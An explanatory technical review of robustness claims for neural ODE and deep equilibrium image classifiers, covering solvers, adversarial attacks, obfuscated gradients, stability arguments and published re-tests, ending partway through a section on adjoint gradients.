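# Adversarial robustness claims for neural ODE and deep equilibrium layers

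## What are neural ODE and deep equilibrium layers, and how is their robustness measured?

Neural ODE layers and deep equilibrium layers are neural network layers that compute their output by solving an equation numerically. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A neural ODE (neural ordinary differential equation) treats the input as the starting state of a differential equation with learned dynamics and returns the state at a later time T. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) applies one learned layer to its own output and returns the point at which applying the layer again changes nothing. In both designs, the amount of computation can vary from one input to the next because the numerical solver stops when its answer is accurate enough.

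Since 2019 many papers have claimed that neural ODE and deep equilibrium layers resist adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong label. The claims draw on the theory of dynamical systems, where stability has an exact meaning. They are hard to check because the usual attacks depend on gradients, which the solver affects.

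### From residual blocks to differential equations

The starting point is the residual network, a common type of image classifier. Each of its blocks computes a correction and adds it to what came in:

h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t), θ(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state (the array of numbers that leaves block t), f is a small network and θ(t) its weights. This update has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation dz/dt = f(z, t). Euler's method repeatedly moves the state in the direction that f gives, using a short step of length Δt: z(t + Δt) = z(t) + Δt·f(z(t), t). A residual block is therefore one Euler step of length 1.

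Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the step length to zero. Their layer uses a single function f with one set of weights in place of the blocks, and its output is a solver's approximation of the exact solution at time T. A unique solution exists if f is continuous in t and has a bounded rate of change in z, which holds for networks with finite weights and the usual activation functions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, replacing six residual blocks with an ODE layer gave a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for the residual network.

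Residual networks match neural ODEs less closely than the formula suggests. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a tight bound on the distance between a residual network's hidden states and the solution of the matching differential equation. The bound does not go to zero as depth increases unless the blocks vary smoothly from one to the next. A theorem about the differential equation therefore does not necessarily hold for an arbitrary residual network or a coarse numerical solution.

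A neural ODE cannot classify images by itself because its output has the same dimension as its input. In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) placed the ODE block between other layers, an arrangement that later work has largely kept. Convolutional layers, called the feature extractor, turn the image into a feature map. The ODE block transforms this map from time 0 to time 1, and a fully connected linear layer converts the result into one score per class. Their comparison network used the same first and last parts but replaced the ODE block with a residual block.

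### Fixed steps and adaptive steps

A fixed-step solver divides the interval from 0 to T in the same way for every input. Yan and colleagues used Euler's method with a step length of 0.1, which takes ten steps per image. RK4, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, evaluates f four times within each step and combines the results, which makes it much more accurate for a given step length. For example, if dz/dt = −z and z = 1 at time 0, the true value at time 1 is 0.368. Euler's method gives 0 with one step and 0.349 with ten, while RK4 gives 0.375 with one step.

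Adaptive solvers choose the step length as they go. The one that recurs throughout this literature is Dopri5, the Dormand–Prince method. For each proposed step it computes two estimates of the next state, one accurate to fourth order and one to fifth, and takes the difference between them as its estimate of the error. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, set out the rule in detail. Let y₀ be the state before the step, y₁ and ŷ₁ the two estimates of the state after it, and n the number of entries in the state. The solver first computes a scale for each entry i, and then the error relative to those scales:

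scᵢ = atol + max(|y₀ᵢ|, |y₁ᵢ|)·rtol

err = √( (1/n) Σᵢ ((y₁ᵢ − ŷ₁ᵢ)/scᵢ)² )

The user sets atol and rtol, the absolute and relative error tolerances, often to a single value. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step and moves on; otherwise it discards the step and tries again from y₀. In both cases it picks the next length from the same formula:

h_new = h · min(10, max(0.9·(1/err)^(1/5), 0.2))

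The factor 0.9 is a safety margin (implementations differ a little here), and the outer limits keep the step from growing more than tenfold or shrinking below a fifth of its current length.

Suppose the state is a single number close to 1, the proposed step is 0.5 long, and the two estimates differ by 0.05. With both tolerances at 0.1, the scale is 0.2 and err is 0.25, so the solver accepts the step and proposes a length of 0.59 for the next step. With both tolerances at 0.001, the scale is 0.002 and err is 25, so the solver rejects the same step and retries with a length of 0.24.

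The step lengths thus depend on the state, which depends on the image, so an attacker who alters the image also alters the sequence of steps. When err is near 1, a tiny alteration can turn an accepted step into a rejected one. The steps can also depend on the other images in a batch. Chen and colleagues noted that a batch can be solved by joining all its states into one large equation, and the solver then controls a single error for all of them.

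There is no standard solver tolerance. Chen and colleagues could loosen theirs to 0.001 in classification without losing accuracy, whereas Huang and colleagues used 0.1 by default. Methods for computing gradients also differ. Chen and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards in time, while Yan and colleagues differentiated through the solver's operations.

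### The fixed point of a single layer

Deep equilibrium models came out of work on text. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and receive the input x afresh at each one. They observed that the hidden state of such a network tends to settle as the depth grows, so that each further layer changes it less. They therefore dropped the stack and solved directly for the state at which it settles:

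z* = f(z*, x)

Finding z* means finding a root of the residual g(z) = f(z, x) − z, which is zero exactly when z is a fixed point. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, a relative of Newton's method that approximates the inverse of g's matrix of derivatives with little computation. The solver starts from z = 0 and stops when the size of the residual falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. If it stops at the limit, the rest of the network uses the state it has reached as the equilibrium.

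A one-dimensional layer shows all of this by hand. Let f(z, x) = 0.5z + x with x = 1. The fixed point solves z = 0.5z + 1, so z* = 2. Applying the layer repeatedly from zero gives:

| Iteration | z | Residual | Distance from z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

A solver with a tolerance of 0.1 stops at the fourth iteration and returns 1.875. With a limit of two iterations, it returns 1.5. On this problem, Broyden's method reaches 2 exactly in two steps. The first step, from 0 to 1, is the same as in plain iteration. The method then calculates the slope of g from the change in the residual over that step (from 1 to 0.5) and uses it to choose the second step.

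The example also shows that convergence in z does not make the output insensitive to x. The fixed point is always 2x, so a change of 0.1 in x moves the output by 0.2. If 0.5 is replaced by 0.9, the layer still converges, though more slowly, but the fixed point becomes 10x and the same change moves the output by 1. Plain iteration also does not converge to every fixed point. The layer f(z, x) = 2z + x has a fixed point at −x, and each pass of plain iteration doubles the distance from it, but a root-finder reaches it easily.

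Real DEQs work in thousands of dimensions, and Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) pointed out in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* that general DEQs come with no guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that the solver converges to it. Monotone DEQs, a restricted family, have that guarantee, but they limit how the layer can be parameterised. The solver's tolerance matters, as it does for neural ODEs. Bai and colleagues made theirs a thousand times looser at test time than in training and lost little performance, but performance fell quickly when they loosened it too far. They trained with the implicit gradient, which comes from differentiating the fixed-point equation and doesn't depend on the path the solver took.

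### Threat models and robust accuracy

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In this literature, the attacker may add any perturbation δ of size at most ε to the image x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this limit applies to the change in each pixel value, while under the ℓ2 norm it applies to the Euclidean length of δ. The set of allowed images around x is called the ε-ball.

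Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. Huang and colleagues used both this limit and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which allow quite different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 pixel values in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, far above the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but greatly exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

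A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defence, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Most robustness claims for neural ODEs and DEQs concern white-box attacks, which are harder to defend against because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the stated limit. The true figure is the accuracy against the worst perturbation within that limit, which nobody can compute directly for a large network. An attack may miss some harmful perturbations, so the accuracy it gives is an upper bound on the true figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has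 to show that no attack can succeed. Only a proof, which gives certified robustness, provides a lower bound. The figure also depends on the denominator. Yan and colleagues counted only images that the model classified correctly before the perturbation, which gives higher figures than the usual share of all test images.

### The attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, which gives the direction in pixel space along which the model's error grows fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full allowed size ε, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, projects the result back into the ball of radius ε around x. A superscript usually gives the number of steps, so PGD²⁰ takes twenty. Huang and colleagues used steps of 0.003 in their ℓ∞ experiments, so twenty steps could cover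 nearly twice the ball's radius. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted term that drops as the score of a wrong class overtakes that of the true one.

Gradient-free attacks need only the model's outputs. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient by changing all the pixels at once in random directions and their opposites, then comparing the losses. Huang and colleagues ran it for 20 iterations with 32 samples. Square changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, without estimating a gradient. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the defended model.

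AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for ordinary networks, is a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that tune their own step size (unrelated to an ODE solver's step size), a gradient-based search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square. Because the set is fixed, its results are comparable across papers, but it was not designed for models that use solvers. An adaptive attack is built for the particular defence under test.

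### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence is to train on attacked images. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training picks those that minimise the average of the worst loss within each image's ε-ball:

min over weights of the average of [ max over δ in the ball of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where y is the true label. PGD-AT approximates the inner maximum by running PGD on each batch. TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and the perturbed image, with a weight that the user sets.

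That weight controls a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained a ten-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. With a weight of 1, the larger version of the network reached 82.74% on clean images and 37.64% under PGD²⁰ at ε = 0.031. With a weight of 6, it reached 76.29% and 45.24%. The network trained with a weight of 6 still reached 44.70% when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000. Such a small drop under a much longer attack makes the robust accuracy figure more credible, although it remains an upper bound.

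### Obfuscated gradients

Attacks that follow gradients fail when the gradients are bad, even if the model is not robust. Earlier work called this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues used the term obfuscated gradients for masking that necessarily results from a defence's design, and they distinguished three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or introduces numerical instability. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness at test time, so a gradient computed from one random draw misestimates the true one. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, which amounts to a very deep network.

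Their wording allows for a defence that shatters its gradients unintentionally. Each of the three causes has a counterpart in solver-based models. An adaptive solver makes numerical decisions that depend on the input, a neural SDE (a neural ODE with a random noise term in its dynamics) is random by construction, and a fixed-point solver evaluates the same layer repeatedly.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all claiming white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that replaced or averaged the faulty gradients broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

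### Why stability looked like a way out

Most of the arguments rely on two notions of stability. An equilibrium of a differential equation is a state at which dz/dt = 0. It is Lyapunov stable if, for any chosen distance, every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays within that distance for all later time. It is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and trajectories that start close enough also converge to it. For dz/dt = −z, the equilibrium at zero has both properties. For dz/dt = 0, the state never changes, so every state is Lyapunov stable but none is asymptotically stable.

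The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the map from image to class scores has Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation of size ε changes each score by at most Kε, so the label cannot change while the top score leads by more than 2Kε. Lyapunov stability gives a weaker guarantee, because it implies that a safe radius exists but not how large it is, and the radius could be a thousandth of 8/255. A well-behaved f ensures neither a small K nor Lyapunov stability. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the gap between two trajectories can still grow by a factor of e^(LT), which is about 148 for L = 5 and T = 1.

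Interest in stable layers came largely from the drawbacks of adversarial training. Huang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points. It also protects poorly against perturbations measured in a different norm from the one used in training. A layer whose dynamics damp small disturbances seemed to offer protection through its architecture, with ordinary training and no such loss of accuracy. For neural ODEs, the disturbance is a shift in the starting state, which is what stability theory deals with. For DEQs, Yang and colleagues describe an expectation that the fixed point would act as a local attractor and pull a disturbed state back. Neither argument fully matches the attack. In the usual neural ODE classifier, the attacker changes the image before the feature extractor, which can enlarge the disturbance before the ODE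 begins. In a DEQ, the perturbed input enters every application of the layer, so the fixed point itself moves.

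## Do non-crossing trajectories and time-invariance limit the effect of a perturbation?

The earliest explanation for the robustness of neural ODEs, from Yan and colleagues, did not rely on Lyapunov stability. They found that small classifiers with an ODE block kept more accuracy under attack than convolutional networks (CNNs) of the same size. They attributed the difference to the fact that two trajectories of a differential equation never cross, and designed a variant, the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE), to strengthen the effect. However, non-crossing does not limit how far a perturbation can grow, and the reasoning behind TisODE covers only a few of the perturbations an attacker can use.

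### The argument from uniqueness

If the dynamics f are continuous in t and have a finite Lipschitz constant L in z, exactly one solution passes through any given state at any given time. Two solutions that were in the same state at the same time would therefore be identical, so solutions with different starting points differ at every later time.

Yan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a state that is a single number. Let z₁(t) be the trajectory that starts from a clean image's feature, and let z₂ and z₃ start a little below and a little above it. Because trajectories cannot cross, z₁ stays between its two neighbours. If an attacker moves the start by less than the distance to the nearer neighbour, the perturbed trajectory z̃₁ also stays between them, so

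|z̃₁(T) − z₁(T)| ≤ |z₃(T) − z₂(T)|

Yan and colleagues conclude that the trajectory of a slightly perturbed image ends close to that of the clean image, so the perturbed image probably keeps its label. They say a CNN has no such bound, and therefore call neural ODE classifiers intrinsically robust.

The right-hand side is the distance between two other trajectories at time T, but uniqueness does not limit its size. For dz/dt = 3z, the solution is z(0)·e^(3t), so trajectories that start at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 reach 18.1, 20.1 and 22.1 at T = 1. They never cross, yet the gap between neighbouring trajectories grows from 0.1 to 2.0.

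Non-crossing trajectories do give a guarantee when the state is one-dimensional and each class occupies an interval of outputs. If the neighbours on both sides of the clean point get the right label, so does every point between them. But this assumes that the model classifies those neighbours correctly, and they are at least as far from the clean point as the perturbed point is.

Because solutions are unique, an exact ODE solution is reversible. The layer can therefore shrink a perturbation but never erase it, which rules out the best possible defence, sending the clean and perturbed states to the same output. A numerical solution can erase a perturbation. For dz/dt = −10z, a single Euler step of 0.1, the step length that Yan and colleagues used, sends every starting point to exactly 0.

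### Several dimensions and the Grönwall bound

When the state has two or more dimensions, neighboring trajectories no longer confine a trajectory between them, because it can pass around them. A small circle of starting points around a clean one remains a closed curve around the clean trajectory, but it can stretch. Under dz₁/dt = 3z₁ and dz₂/dt = −3z₂, a circle of radius 0.1 becomes an ellipse with half-axes of 2.0 and 0.005 at T = 1. The ODE block in the MNIST network of Yan and colleagues worked on a 64-channel feature map with thousands of values, and an attacker needs only one direction in which a perturbation grows.

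The general bound is Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues also cite. Let u(t) be the distance between two trajectories. Each trajectory equals its starting point plus the integral of f along it. Subtracting one from the other and applying the Lipschitz constant gives

u(t) ≤ u(0) + L ∫₀ᵗ u(s) ds

Call the right-hand side v(t). Its derivative is L·u(t), which is at most L·v(t), so v(t)·e^(−Lt) never increases. Since v(0) = u(0), it follows that

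u(T) ≤ u(0)·e^(LT)

The equation dz/dt = 3z reaches this bound exactly. The equation dz/dt = −3z has the same Lipschitz constant, so the bound again allows twentyfold growth, but the gap between trajectories shrinks by a factor of twenty. Because e^(LT) is never below 1, the bound cannot show that a layer damps a perturbation.

This kind of bound also does not set neural ODEs apart from ordinary networks. If each of N residual blocks adds a correction with Lipschitz constant K, the gap between two inputs grows by at most a factor of 1 + K per block, or (1 + K)^N overall. Ten Euler steps of length 0.1 with L = 3 amount to ten blocks with K = 0.3, so their bound is 1.3¹⁰, or 13.8, lower than the 20.1 for the exact solution. The claim that CNNs have no bound on the deviation is therefore wrong under the assumption that Yan and colleagues make for neural ODEs.

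The bound is useful only when L is small. *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) builds the dynamics from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of their input, to keep L low. Even with L = 1 and T = 1, the bound allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of 2.7. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) uses a sharper constant, based on logarithmic norms, that can fall below 1. According to the paper, standard gradient training generally does not keep this constant moderate, so an ordinary neural ODE may amplify perturbations considerably.

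### TisODE and the shift identity

Yan and colleagues considered L too difficult to bound directly and looked for another way to control the gap between neighbouring trajectories. In their plain network, f receives the time t as an extra input channel. TisODE removes that channel, so that f depends on the state alone. A solution that starts from a state on the clean trajectory then follows the same path, only ahead in time. If z̃(0) = z(T′), then z̃(t) = z(t + T′) for all t, and at time T

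‖z̃(T) − z(T)‖ = ‖z(T + T′) − z(T)‖

The right-hand side depends only on the clean trajectory. It equals the size of the integral of f from T to T + T′, which is small if the state has almost stopped moving by time T. Yan and colleagues therefore added a steady-state loss to training:

L_ss = Σᵢ ‖ ∫ from T to 2T of |f(zᵢ(t))| dt ‖

The sum runs over the training samples, and the absolute value applies to each entry of f separately. They gave this term a weight of 0.1. It requires solving the equation up to 2T during training, twice as far as the classifier needs.

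The identity holds only if the clean trajectory passes through the perturbed start between time 0 and time T. Under dz/dt = 3z with z(0) = 1, a perturbed start of 1.1 meets this condition because the clean trajectory reaches 1.1 at T′ = 0.032. A perturbed start of 0.9 fails it because the clean trajectory, extended backward, passes through 0.9 before time 0. The gap at T then depends on the movement just before T, which the steady-state loss leaves out.

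In several dimensions, the condition that the perturbed start lies on the original trajectory almost always fails, because a trajectory is a curve and has zero volume. With ten Euler steps, the solver visits only ten states after the first, so at most ten perturbed starts satisfy the condition exactly.

A two-dimensional example shows that a perturbation can grow even when the clean trajectory has a small steady-state loss. Let dz₁/dt = −5z₁ and dz₂/dt = 3z₂, with a clean start at (1, 0). The clean trajectory moves along the horizontal axis to (0.007, 0) at T = 1 and then barely moves, so its steady-state loss is 0.007. A trajectory with a perturbed start at (1, 0.1) reaches (0.007, 2.0) at the same time.

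Yan and colleagues trained TisODE on both clean images and images with added Gaussian noise, which makes this failure less likely. If the steady-state loss covers the noisy images too, the dynamics must settle from several starting points around each clean image. But trajectories from two of those points can still settle in different places.

### The identity map

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest example of a layer that meets every condition Yan and colleagues proposed but does not shrink perturbations. All the weights of f are zero, so dz/dt = 0 and the state never moves. Trajectories therefore do not cross, the dynamics do not depend on time, and the steady-state loss is exactly zero. The layer's output equals its input, so each perturbation reaches the final linear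 layer at full size.

Kang and colleagues say that such a layer has no Lyapunov-stable equilibrium. They use the term only for equilibria where all eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of f) have negative real parts, which makes nearby states converge. The identity layer does not meet this condition, although it is Lyapunov stable in the usual sense.

The example proves that non-crossing trajectories and a small steady-state loss do not guarantee robustness. It does not prove that a trained TisODE is close to the identity, although the steady-state loss and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that Yan and colleagues also used both push f towards zero.

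Kang and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the starting states of a trained plain neural ODE. Many had positive real parts, each marking a direction in which the linearised dynamics push nearby states apart. This measurement covers only the start of each trajectory, but it suggests that the stretching in the examples above also occurs in trained networks. Their model, SODEF, adds penalties intended to make the real parts negative.

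### The scores of Yan and colleagues

The case for robustness also rested on experiments, whose results could hold even if the explanation fails. Yan and colleagues used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImgNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that they assembled, with images resized to 128 by 128 pixels. Their small networks had four convolutional layers and about 140,000 parameters for MNIST and SVHN, and nine convolutional layers and about 280,000 parameters for ImgNet10. They trained each model three times and reported the average accuracy on images that it had classified correctly before the attack.

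After training on clean images alone, the neural ODE was much more accurate than the CNN under FGSM attack on SVHN. It kept 43.0% accuracy against the CNN's 13.7% at 5/255, and 30.9% against 5.4% at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.3, the neural ODE scored 42.1% and the CNN 24.0%. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment with FGSM at 8/255, the CNN scored 24.3%, the plain neural ODE 31.2% and TisODE 33.6%.

They then trained all three kinds of model on clean and noisy images together and added PGD attacks. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

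| Dataset and attack | CNN | Plain neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM 0.3 | 54.2 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MNIST, PGD 0.2 | 32.9 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| MNIST, PGD 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| SVHN, FGSM 5/255 | 25.3 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| SVHN, PGD 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| ImgNet10, FGSM 5/255 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| ImgNet10, PGD 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

The neural ODE beats the CNN in every row, but its lead varies widely. On ImgNet10, which has the largest images, the lead under FGSM at 5/255 is 7.7 points after clean training and 1.1 points after training with noise. The lead under PGD at 5/255 is also 1.1 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. TisODE improves on the plain neural ODE by 0.2 to 4.2 points in the table, much less than the neural ODE's lead over the CNN on MNIST and SVHN.

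One control experiment suggests that continuous dynamics may explain only part of the neural ODE's lead over the ordinary CNN. On MNIST, Yan and colleagues compared a neural ODE that took twenty Euler steps with a residual network that applied one block twenty times with the same weights, so both models had the same number of parameters and function evaluations. After clean training, the neural ODE scored 53.4% and the residual network 49.7% under FGSM at 0.3, a much smaller gap than the 18-point lead over the CNN in the main experiment. Under PGD at 0.2, they scored 11.8% and 4.8%. Much of the original lead under FGSM seems to come from reusing the same weights, which a residual network can also do.

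TisODE's most striking score comes from an MNIST experiment that adversarially trained a CNN, a plain neural ODE and TisODE on FGSM images at 0.3. All three scored above 98% under FGSM. Under PGD at 0.3, the CNN fell to 5.3% and the plain neural ODE to 12.3%, so they had learned to withstand FGSM and little else. TisODE kept 78.9%. It may have learned something more general, or PGD may have worked badly against it, and the experiments included no gradient-free attack that could distinguish the two.

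Yan and colleagues also combined TisODE with other defences. With input randomisation, which randomly resizes or pads each image before classification, TisODE scored 71.0% on SVHN under PGD at 5/255, against 64.5% for a CNN with the same defence. Randomisation at test time makes the gradients stochastic, so neither score is good evidence of robustness without an attack that averages over the randomness.

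### Re-tests under stronger attacks

Kang and colleagues retested plain neural ODEs and TisODE as baselines for SODEF. In one set of experiments, they used an MNIST network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, like that of Yan and colleagues, but used a fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver and trained without noise. Under PGD at 0.3, the plain neural ODE kept 0.29% accuracy and TisODE 0.4%, where Yan and colleagues had reported 13.0% and 13.2%. This was not an exact replication, and the training, solver and attack settings may all have contributed to the difference. But an intrinsically robust architecture should not need noisy training images to be robust.

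A second set of experiments used larger networks as feature extractors, with a ResNet-18 on MNIST and strong open-source models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). The scores below are percentages. The "No ODE" column gives scores for the same kind of network without the ODE layer.

| Dataset and attack | No ODE | Plain neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM 0.3 | 10.03 | 29.6 | 36.70 |
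| MNIST, PGD 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.1 | 47.31 | 45.23 | 43.28 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD 0.1 | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD 0.1 | 2.39 | 3.36 | 6.82 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 4.06 |

On MNIST, the ODE layer clearly improves accuracy under the one-step attack but barely improves it under PGD. On CIFAR-10, both ODE models do slightly worse than the undefended network under FGSM. Under AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the table, the plain neural ODE has 1.33% accuracy and TisODE has 4.06%, although all three models classify about 88% of clean images correctly.

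A single attack can overestimate robustness, as the separate parts of AutoAttack show. On CIFAR-100, one of its two PGD variants, run alone, left the network without an ODE layer with 23.30% accuracy, the plain neural ODE with 6.75%, and TisODE with 14.32%. The full set of attacks reduced the accuracy of the network without an ODE layer to zero, so its 23.30% came entirely from the weakness of the one attack. Square, the query-based attack, left all three models above 84%, so the gradient-based attacks caused most of the loss in accuracy.

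These re-tests also have flaws. The PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.1, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each step was as long as the allowed radius, so the attack could not make fine adjustments. Kang and colleagues also appear to have applied the radius to normalised pixel values, where 0.1 corresponds to about 0.02 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, less than the common 8/255. The text and tables of their paper disagree on TisODE, with the text giving 3.44% for CIFAR-100 under PGD and the table 6.82%. A better-tuned attack could only lower the scores, and the discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion.

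Kang and colleagues also report a result that favours the plain neural ODE. They applied FGSM to the features entering the ODE layer rather than to the image. With perturbations limited to 0.5, accuracy fell to zero for the network without an ODE layer and to 18.5% for the plain neural ODE. The layer therefore changes how the classifier responds to perturbed features, but FGSM is a weak attack, and the protection did not carry over to strong attacks on the image.

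### Later uses of the argument

The non-crossing argument kept appearing after Kang and colleagues published their counterexample. Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), repeats it along with the original scores. De Marinis and colleagues restate it in their literature review, even though their analysis starts from a constant that can be far above 1. *Ortho-ODE* presents the theorem as a proposition before turning to the Grönwall bound. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes a related claim, arguing from an upper bound that neural ODEs have "natural robustness", and reports that they did better than networks trained with three kinds of adversarial training.

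Pandey, Chasmai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs*, applied the argument to medical scans. Their model outlines an organ in a new scan after seeing only a few labelled examples. They reason that the trajectories of the labelled examples surround those of the new scan and keep its features close to the right class. But their features have 512 channels, so a few trajectories cannot enclose another one. The model outperformed its baselines under seven attacks, but its training also included Gaussian noise and two extra losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of non-crossing. They also mention another possible explanation for the robustness of neural ODEs, which is that adaptive solvers mask gradients, and their model used an adaptive solver.

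The scores in *Ortho-ODE* offer little independent support. For MNIST under FGSM at 5/255, Purohit reports 49.10% for the plain neural ODE and 50.23% for TisODE, close to the 49.4% and 51.6% that Yan and colleagues reported for SVHN under the same attack. Purohit's MNIST scores under PGD at 0.2 and 0.3 also nearly match those of Yan and colleagues. An MNIST classifier should lose little accuracy at 5/255, and the plain neural ODE of Yan and colleagues still scored 83.5% on MNIST at 0.15, a perturbation limit more than seven times as large.

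## How does an attacker get gradients through an ODE solver, and where do they go wrong?

PGD and most of AutoAttack need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. In a neural ODE classifier, ordinary backpropagation handles the feature extractor and the final linear layer. For the ODE block between them, an attacker can use either the adjoint method or backpropagation through the solver's steps. The two methods differentiate different functions, and an attacker who uses the wrong one can make a vulnerable model look robust.

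### The adjoint equation

Let a(t) be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the state z(t). Over a short time s, the state moves by approximately s·f:

z(t + s) = z(t) + s·f(z(t), t) + terms of order s²

The loss depends on z(t) only through z(t + s), so the chain rule gives

a(t)ᵀ = a(t + s)ᵀ (I + s·∂f/∂z) + terms of order s²

where I is the identity matrix and ∂f/∂z is the Jacobian of f. Subtracting a(t + s)ᵀ from both sides, dividing by −s and letting s go to zero gives the adjoint equation:

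da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂z

An attacker uses it in four steps:

1. Solve the ODE forward from z(0) to z(T) and keep only z(T).
2. Compute a(T), the gradient of the loss with respect to z(T), by ordinary backpropagation through the linear layer.
3. Solve the equations for z and a together from time T back to time 0. The state has to come along because the Jacobian depends on it.
4. Take a(0), the gradient with respect to the feature map, and backpropagate it through the feature extractor to the pixels.

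Training also needs a gradient for the weights, which adds one more integral to the backward solve. An attacker who changes only the image can skip that integral.

### Backpropagation through the solver

Backpropagation through the solver treats each solver step as a network layer. For an Euler step of length h from zₙ to zₙ₊₁, the chain rule gives

aₙᵀ = aₙ₊₁ᵀ (I + h·∂f/∂z), with the Jacobian taken at zₙ

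Each backward step needs the state at the start of the matching forward step, so the program must store that state or recompute it. With an adaptive solver, the simplest implementation also stores the steps the solver rejected. In *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020) compared the resources these methods use with those of their own method, ACA. ACA stores the accepted times and states on the forward pass, then reruns and differentiates one step at a time on the backward pass.

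In the table, F is the number of layers in f, N and R are the numbers of accepted steps forward and backward, and m is the average number of attempts per step. The example uses F = 5, N = R = 10 and m = 2. The formulas show scaling, not exact counts.

| Method | Memory | Example | Computation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through all attempts | F·N·m | 100 | 2·F·N·m | 200 |
| Adjoint method | F | 5 | F·(N + R)·m | 200 |
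| ACA | F + N | 15 | F·N·(m + 1) | 150 |

The adjoint method became popular because it uses little memory, but checkpointing, which stores selected states and recomputes the rest, removes most of that advantage. *ANODE* (Gholami, Keutzer and Biros, 2019) stores only the input of each ODE block. On the backward pass, it solves one block again, keeps the steps, differentiates them and frees the memory before moving to the next block. *A memory-efficient neural ODE framework based on high-level adjoint differentiation* (2022) combines checkpointing with a discrete adjoint, which is derived from the solver's own steps and is therefore consistent with them.

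### A gradient with the wrong sign

A network that solves dz/dt = −3z from time 0 to time 1 with a single Euler step computes z(1) = z(0) − 3z(0) = −2z(0), so its derivative is −2. The adjoint equation is da/dt = 3a, and solving it accurately backwards from a(1) = 1 gives a(0) = e^(−3), or about +0.05. This is the derivative of the exact ODE solution, which the network does not compute.

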